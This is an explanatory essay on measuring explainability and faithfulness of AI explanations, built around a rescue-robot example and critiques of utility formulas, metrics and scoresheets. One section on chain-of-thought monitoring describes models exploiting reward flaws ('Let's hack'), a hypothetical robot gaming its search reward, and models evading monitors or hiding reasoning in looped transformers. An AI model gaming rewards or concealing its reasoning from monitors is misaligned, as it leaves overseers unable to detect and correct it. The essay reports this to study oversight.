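If readers predict 80 of 100 rooms correctly without the robot's account and 86 with it, the gain is 6 out of a possible 20 rooms, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 percent, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The conclusion was the same when the readers saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

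Mayne and colleagues also had other models explain the same answers. A model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as a sign that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, again killing the men. This case looks like an attempt to hide a bias, which was not the general pattern. In the income prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the second case had a different level of education, and no more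 likely when it had a different sex or race. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models mostly had trouble putting the most relevant factors into words.

This test uses pairs from real data, so it would also miss a robot that decides by heat but cites sound as its reason, unless the data included a warm, silent room.

The test is also harder to apply when the output is more than a yes or no. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model explaining that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can predict that a summary about the 2024 Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but can't predict the wording. For a robot that writes whole plans, a tester would have to ask for a prediction of something coarser than the full plan, such as which floor the robot will search first.

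### Reading the reasoning for warning signs

Some readers don't need a complete account. Suppose the designers reward the robot for every room it searches, and its chain of thought contains the line "Opening the door counts as a search, so I can move on." The line doesn't mention heat or sound, but a supervisor who reads it knows that something is wrong. Korbak and colleagues argue that developers should use the chain of thought this way, by running monitors, which are automated systems that read it and flag suspicious behaviour. They accept that monitors will miss some misbehaviour. *Monitorability* is how well such monitoring can work. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit flaws in their rewards often write openly that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

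They distinguish two reasons why a model might write down what matters. One is a *propensity* to think out loud when it doesn't have to, which training could weaken. The other is *necessity*. Most current language models are transformers, in which information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers and can return to the lower layers only as text the model has written. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can carry out must therefore pass through the chain of thought. The robot can compare 70 with 60 without writing anything down, but to plan a route through forty rooms with several closed corridors it would probably have to write down intermediate results. The algebra scores fit this argument, because the model relied most on its written reasoning where it did worst without it.

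An agent that needs to reason in text must write out some of its reasoning, but the rest may stay inside the network. People may also be unable to understand what it writes, although current models mostly use words as people do. Some dangerous acts also need very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitorability is fragile. For example, if the manufacturer rewarded the agent for writing chains of thought that look safe, the line about opening doors might disappear while the behaviour continued.

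*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides monitorability into *legibility*, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage*, whether the text contains everything a person needs to reach the same output. These are close to explicitness and completeness. Neither requires the model to have used the reasoning, so "Crew rules forbid entry to rooms this unstable, and this room is at 70 percent" could score perfectly on both and still be only a justification. Emmons and colleagues present their scores as a complement to tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

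Recent developments suggest that the warning about fragility was reasonable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often overall, so a model's behaviour can improve while its reasoning becomes less useful as evidence.

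Fortune (2026) reports a further concern about Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once. This lets a model take more steps without writing them down. The safety experts Fortune describes were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

### Interpretation or justification?

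A justification need not draw on the model, so any capable outsider could write one. Mayne and colleagues found that language models' own explanations improved predictions more than explanations from stronger outsiders did. This comparison is therefore the best evidence that language models can supply interpretations in Rosenfeld and Richardson's sense. The gains were modest, so the interpretations are only partly faithful.

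The algebra reasoning is also an interpretation, at least of the steps that changed the answer when the researchers altered them. For the easy science questions, the results give no way to tell the reasoning from a justification. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures was a justification, since the model stopped applying it when the men and women changed places.

The case of the omitted hint is the hardest to classify. When the reasoning had an indirect effect, it shows part of the process that led to the answer. But if the teammate asks why the robot changed its answer about room 15, the sentence about weak sounds is a justification, because it only supports the new answer.

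None of these texts makes the model transparent in Rosenfeld and Richardson's sense, because none describes the network's calculations between one word and the next. A single message can also mix the two kinds of text. The robot might write, "Collapse risk is above 60 percent, so I skipped the room. Entering it would also have broken crew rules." The first sentence may describe the model and the second may only defend the decision, but the teammate can't tell this from the wording. An engineer could find out by giving the robot a room with a 50 percent collapse risk that the rules forbid it to enter, and another with a 70 percent risk that they allow it to enter.

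## Can the definitions be turned into scores?

A fire service choosing between the tree robot and the network robot could test how often each one is right, how well its display matches the model, and how quickly a crew can use it. It would still have to use these separate results to make one decision. In their 2019 preprint, Rosenfeld and Richardson propose combining such results into one number, which they call utility.

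They score the agent's predictions (L), the interpretation (I) and the user's side (E). Each can have several goals, such as accuracy and fairness for L, or explicitness and faithfulness for I. Every goal gets a grade from 0 to 1 and an importance above 0, and the importances add up to 1. The utility is the product over all n goals:

utility = (Imp₁ × Grade₁) × (Imp₂ × Grade₂) × … × (Impₙ × Gradeₙ)

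A single grade of 0 makes the whole utility 0. Rosenfeld and Richardson want this for hard constraints. If a robot has to be fair and isn't, its grade for fairness is 0, and no amount of accuracy can make up for it.

### Weights that cancel out

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the formula is equal to:

utility = (Imp₁ × … × Impₙ) × (Grade₁ × … × Gradeₙ)

The fire service uses the same importances for every robot it compares, so their product is the same number each time. That number can raise or lower all the utilities together, but it can't change which robot scores higher. Suppose the service cares mostly about faithfulness:

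| | Faithfulness | Explicitness | Ease of use | Original utility | Importances as exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Robot P | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00405 | 0.71 |
| Robot Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.00405 | 0.60 |

The importances multiply to 0.018 and each robot's grades multiply to 0.225, so the robots tie, even though Robot P is much better at what the service values most. Rosenfeld and Richardson expect a designer to settle a conflict between transparency and accuracy by choosing how important each one is, but under their formula that choice can't settle it.

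The size of the utility is also hard to interpret. If all goals are equally important, a robot with perfect grades gets 0.25 for two goals and 0.04 for three, so its score falls when the service adds a goal that the robot meets perfectly.

The last column of the table uses a repair that is not Rosenfeld and Richardson's, with the importances as exponents:

utility = Grade₁^Imp₁ × Grade₂^Imp₂ × … × Gradeₙ^Impₙ

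For Robot P, this is 0.9^0.6 × 0.5^0.3 × 0.5^0.1, or about 0.71. The weights now affect the ranking, and a robot with perfect grades gets 1 however many goals there are. A grade of 0 still makes the utility 0, as in the original, but a grade slightly above 0 now lowers it less. Compared with a perfect grade, 0.01 for fairness cuts the original utility by 99 percent, but the repaired one by only 37 percent if fairness has an importance of 0.1. A service with an absolute requirement should therefore set a pass mark and check that the robot meets it before calculating the utility.

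### What earns a grade?

Both versions need grades, but Rosenfeld and Richardson don't specify a scale for explicitness or faithfulness. The choice of scale can determine which robot scores higher. Suppose the tree robot is right in 90 percent of rooms and the network robot in 94 percent. The tree's display always matches the tree, and the surrogate matches the network in 96 percent of rooms. An engineer who values accuracy and faithfulness equally can multiply the two grades.

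She might object that a coin toss would match the network in half the rooms, so a display that did no better should score 0 for faithfulness, not 0.5. She could rescale faithfulness so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 100 percent stays at 1, and do the same for accuracy.

| Scale | Tree robot | Network robot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain percentages for both | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| Faithfulness stretched | 0.900 | 0.865 |
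| Both stretched | 0.800 | 0.810 |

The lead changes hands twice, although the robots are the same throughout.

Rosenfeld and Richardson define explainability as the user's understanding, but they score it, as E, by the user's acceptance of the interpretation. They suggest measuring acceptance by the user's performance and by two questionnaires, the NASA Task Load Index for workload and the System Usability Scale. A crew might readily accept the message "No sign of a person in the room" and find it very easy to use, and the robot would then get a high score for a false message. Rosenfeld and Richardson also name explicitness, faithfulness and transparency as separate goals for I. Transparency combines the other two, so a service that graded all three would count the same qualities twice.

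They suggest yes-or-no grades as one solution. Only robots that meet every goal then have a utility above 0, and those robots all have the same utility, so the formula works like a checklist.

### Rules, features and stability

One of the two, Rosenfeld, later tried to supply the missing measures. In *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he proposed four metrics that an engineer can calculate without a user study. He also treated "transparency" and "fidelity" as synonyms, so transparency no longer included explicitness by definition.

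| Metric | What the engineer measures | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| D, performance difference | How much better the black box performs than a transparent model | The gain has to justify the loss of transparency |
| R, rules | The number of rules in the explanation | Performance falls by λ × (rules − c) |
| F, features | The number of features behind the explanation | Performance falls by λ × (features − c) |
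| S, stability | How similar the explanations are when the data change slightly | Performance falls by λ × (1 − similarity) |

An explanation can have up to c rules or features without penalty, and λ is the penalty for each additional one. In Rosenfeld's example, λ is 0.005, c is 1 and the explanation has five rules. The four extra rules bring a penalty of 4 × 0.005 = 0.02, so a model that was 95 percent accurate would score 0.93. Rosenfeld suggests that c might be around seven, based on the psychologist George Miller's estimate of how many items people can keep in mind, but leaves this to further studies.

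A count of rules doesn't reflect their wording. With the same settings, the two-line display in milliradians would lose 0.005 and the crew's four-line version in percentages would lose 0.015, although only the crew's version is useful at a doorway. A tree with 4,096 leaves would lose about 20.5 from an accuracy that can't exceed 1, which at least agrees with Rosenfeld's view that nobody should call a tree with thousands of rules explainable.

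He is more careful about features. An edge in a photograph combines many pixels, but he would count it as one feature as long as the intended user understands it equally well. This is sensible, but the engineer then has to find out what the user understands before she can calculate F.

Stability here is tested by varying the training data, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested their self-explaining network by varying its input. The engineer draws slightly different samples from the rescue records, produces an explanation from each, and compares the explanations. One suitable measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If one sample gives "heat, collapse risk" and another gives "heat, sound, collapse risk", the similarity is 2/3 and the penalty is λ/3.

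A display that always named collapse risk would be perfectly stable, whatever the model did. Rosenfeld mentions an existing test that would detect this problem, in which researchers shuffle all the labels in the training data. If the explanation then stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the model learned.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Rosenfeld describes D in two ways. In his list of metrics, D compares the agent with the logic in its explanation, which for the network robot would be the surrogate tree. In his detailed account, D compares the black box with the best transparent model anyone has found, which could be a tree the engineer trained directly on the rescue records.

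The second comparison helps a buyer choose between a black box and a transparent model. If the black box is 99.5 percent accurate and the best transparent model is 95.5 percent accurate, the difference δ is 0.04. A hospital that requires a gain of at least 5 percentage points to give up transparency would choose the transparent model, while one that requires only 3 would choose the black box.

He goes further and claims that if δ is zero, the two models are equivalent. They needn't be. Suppose the network and a tree each give the right answer in 95 of 100 rooms, and no room defeats both. The network is wrong in five rooms where the tree is right, and the tree is wrong in five others where the network is right. With only two possible answers, they disagree in all ten. In general, for error rates e₁ and e₂ and a share s of cases that both get wrong:

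disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2s

With 5 percent errors each, the disagreement can be anything from 0 to 10 percent, and δ is zero throughout.

Rosenfeld's opening example depends on the same fact. An imaginary company's agent finds 99.5 percent of cancers and radiologists find 97 percent, but they miss different ones. Their success rates differ by 2.5 percentage points, but they disagree about 3.5 percent of the cancers. He hopes they will find every cancer together, which is possible only because their mistakes don't overlap.

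His advice to use the more transparent of two equally accurate models is still good. The service would then replace the network with the tree, and the tree's own rules would describe its decisions. But the service couldn't keep the network and use the tree to explain it, because the explanation would be wrong for ten rooms. This matters especially for fairness. If all five of the network's errors were in care homes and the tree's were scattered among offices, an inspector who relied on δ would see a difference of zero and have no reason to investigate.

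Rosenfeld notes that D resembles an older metric that counted disagreements directly. He preferred to measure performance because it makes different kinds of explanation easier to compare and shows the gain in accuracy alongside the loss of fidelity. An engineer checking whether a display matches the robot should also use the older count. Even that count can miss a difference in reasoning, as it did with the robot that decided by heat and its surrogate that decided by sound.

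### Should people take part in the test?

Rosenfeld wants metrics like these because he distrusts user studies, at least on their own. They are hard to run, and researchers may design them in a way that confirms their own method works. He mainly objects that people may like an explanation, or do better with it, even when its logic differs from the agent's. He repeats Rudin's question of what a study of such an explanation evaluates.

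He is right about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg excluded human ratings from tests of it for similar reasons. His case is weaker for explicitness. He cites the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as a sign that user studies may have limited value. But those experiments were user studies, and they found that people who could see inside the model were worse at correcting its mistake. R and F would have scored the simple two-feature model well without revealing this problem.

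He also claims that his metrics can't suffer from confirmation bias, because they don't depend on the task or the method. But he leaves λ and c to be set through user studies. Until someone measures how much harder an extra rule makes an explanation to follow, a value of 0.005 is a guess. Lage and colleagues' tests with rule lists about aliens suggest that a single penalty won't be enough, since a new concept could slow people about twice as much as extra length.

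Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had already described how tests with and without people fit together. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), they call human evaluation essential but not easy, and distinguish three kinds of evaluation:

| Kind | Who takes part | Task | On the rescue robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People from the intended audience | The real one | Firefighters search a training building with the handheld |
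| Human-grounded | Often members of the public | A simplified one | Volunteers predict "search" or "skip" from the three lines |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A calculation that stands in for quality | An engineer counts the rules |

*Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of doctors using a diagnosis-support system to make diagnoses, so that researchers can compare their results with a reasonable baseline. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a demanding benchmark for application-grounded tests: how much people's explanations help other people do the same task. The fire service could compare the handheld with an experienced firefighter who gives her reasons over the radio.

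Simplified tasks are useful because the intended users are often hard to recruit, as *Explaining Explanations* (2018) points out, and because researchers can't always reproduce a goal such as catching errors in a safety-critical job. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or do the forward and counterfactual simulations used to test explicitness. The apartment and alien experiments are both human-grounded. They can show what slows or misleads readers in general, but not whether an explanation will help a crew rescue more survivors.

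Functionally grounded tests are the cheapest, and sometimes they are the only option, for example when a method is unfinished or an experiment on people would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate for types of model that have already been tested with people, according to the passage quoted in *Explanation from Specification* (2020). For example, counting the questions in a decision tree makes sense if earlier studies have found that people can use such trees and that shorter ones are easier. On this view, Rosenfeld's R and F should be used after a series of user studies, as a cheap substitute for another one.

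Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could look for a few hidden factors that account for the pattern, such as whether a task needs a global or a local explanation and how expert its users are. For the robot, the rows might be a decision at a doorway, a debriefing and an accident inquiry. A rule list might do well in all three, while a full log might do well only in the inquiry. Rosenfeld and Richardson correctly object that the three kinds of evaluation don't include a way to quantify the parts of I and E, but the table would preserve differences between tasks that are lost in a single utility.

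### What the existing metrics cover

The 2026 review by Dembinsky and colleagues covers literature up to January 2025. Of its 41 groups of functionally grounded metrics, 18 measure fidelity directly and 3 do so partly. Another 12 concern plausibility, and only 2 concern whether a method gives the same explanation when rerun. Measures of an explanation's size, including Rosenfeld's R and F, form a single group with 51 references.

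The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known right answer. Rosenfeld and Richardson recommend a version in which people mark the words or parts of an image that justify a label. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that scores based on human markings tend to reflect plausibility rather than fidelity, as Jacovi and Goldberg had argued.

Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good result, so an engineer who gets 0.8 on a fidelity test usually can't look up whether that is acceptable. Dembinsky and colleagues advise comparing the score with that of a random or naive explanation and using several complementary metrics. They found no agreement on how to combine the results. Some researchers use weighted sums, which would let perfect explicitness offset a display that had nothing to do with the model. Others use harmonic means, which fall to 0 if any score is 0.

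Dembinsky and colleagues also explain why a high score on one property can be worthless. An explanation that names the same concept for every input is short and completely stable, but unlikely to be correct. They put fidelity first and consider brevity and plausibility only once an explanation is technically reliable. A fire service could follow the same order by first rejecting robots whose displays don't match their models, then checking which of the remaining displays is easiest to read.

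Some methods produce an explanation by maximising the same quantity that researchers later use to test it. For example, an engineer who fits a surrogate to agree with the network and then reports that agreement has tested only what she optimised. Few metrics are ready to use on a robot that explains itself in sentences. The review found that researchers had applied only 2 of the 41 groups of metrics to natural-language explanations, though Dembinsky and colleagues think another 15 could be adapted. They classified the metrics but didn't compare their results, so the review can't show which ones agree in practice. They also think automatic scores can't replace studies of whether an explanation helps people.

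### A scoresheet without numbers

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) gives no total score. The sheet fits on part of a page and consists mostly of boxes to tick. It covers access to the source code, training data and developers, and whether users have been told how the system works and how well. It also records which questions the system can answer about its decisions, including "why?", "why not?", "what if?" and what the agent will do next. Another row lists the concepts used in its explanations, such as goals, beliefs and actions. A service that used the sheet would therefore ask about the robot's plans, which Rosenfeld and Richardson's definitions leave out.

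Under "veracity", which is close to faithfulness, the assessor rates the reliability of the explanations as low or high and records what the developers did to ensure it. Explanations that come directly from the decision-making module or its log normally get a high rating, while those from a separate model need testing. Winikoff and colleagues suggest looking for two situations in which the system behaves differently but the features given in its explanation are the same. The robot that decides by heat but displays sound as its reason would fail this test, because it searches a warm, silent room and skips a cold, silent one, even though the sound score is 0 in both.

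They completed the sheet for six systems, including these four:

| System | Are the explanations reliable? | Can it explain single decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending activities for a trip | No information on how anyone ensures this | Yes, in many forms |
| A generator of medical images | Not applicable | No, it gives only a confidence level |
| A planner for a service robot | High, from the planner's own records | Yes, but developers have to assemble the answers by hand |
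| Simulated search-and-rescue drones | High, from logs | Yes, automatically |

The sheet shows a buyer both the variety of ChatGPT's answers and the lack of evidence of reliability. A single total could easily have put ChatGPT near the top because of that variety.

For a service that has to specify or compare robots, the sheet is more usable than the utility formula because it needs no invented weights. But it only records evidence that has to come from elsewhere. "High" has no numerical definition, so two assessors could disagree about whether a surrogate that matches its network in 96 percent of rooms rates "high". The sheet also doesn't test comprehension. Winikoff and colleagues tell assessors to identify the users and their goals, then judge whether the information is adequate for them, which leaves explicitness to the assessor's opinion. So far only the three of them have used the sheet,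 and at least one of them helped to develop three of the six systems they assessed.
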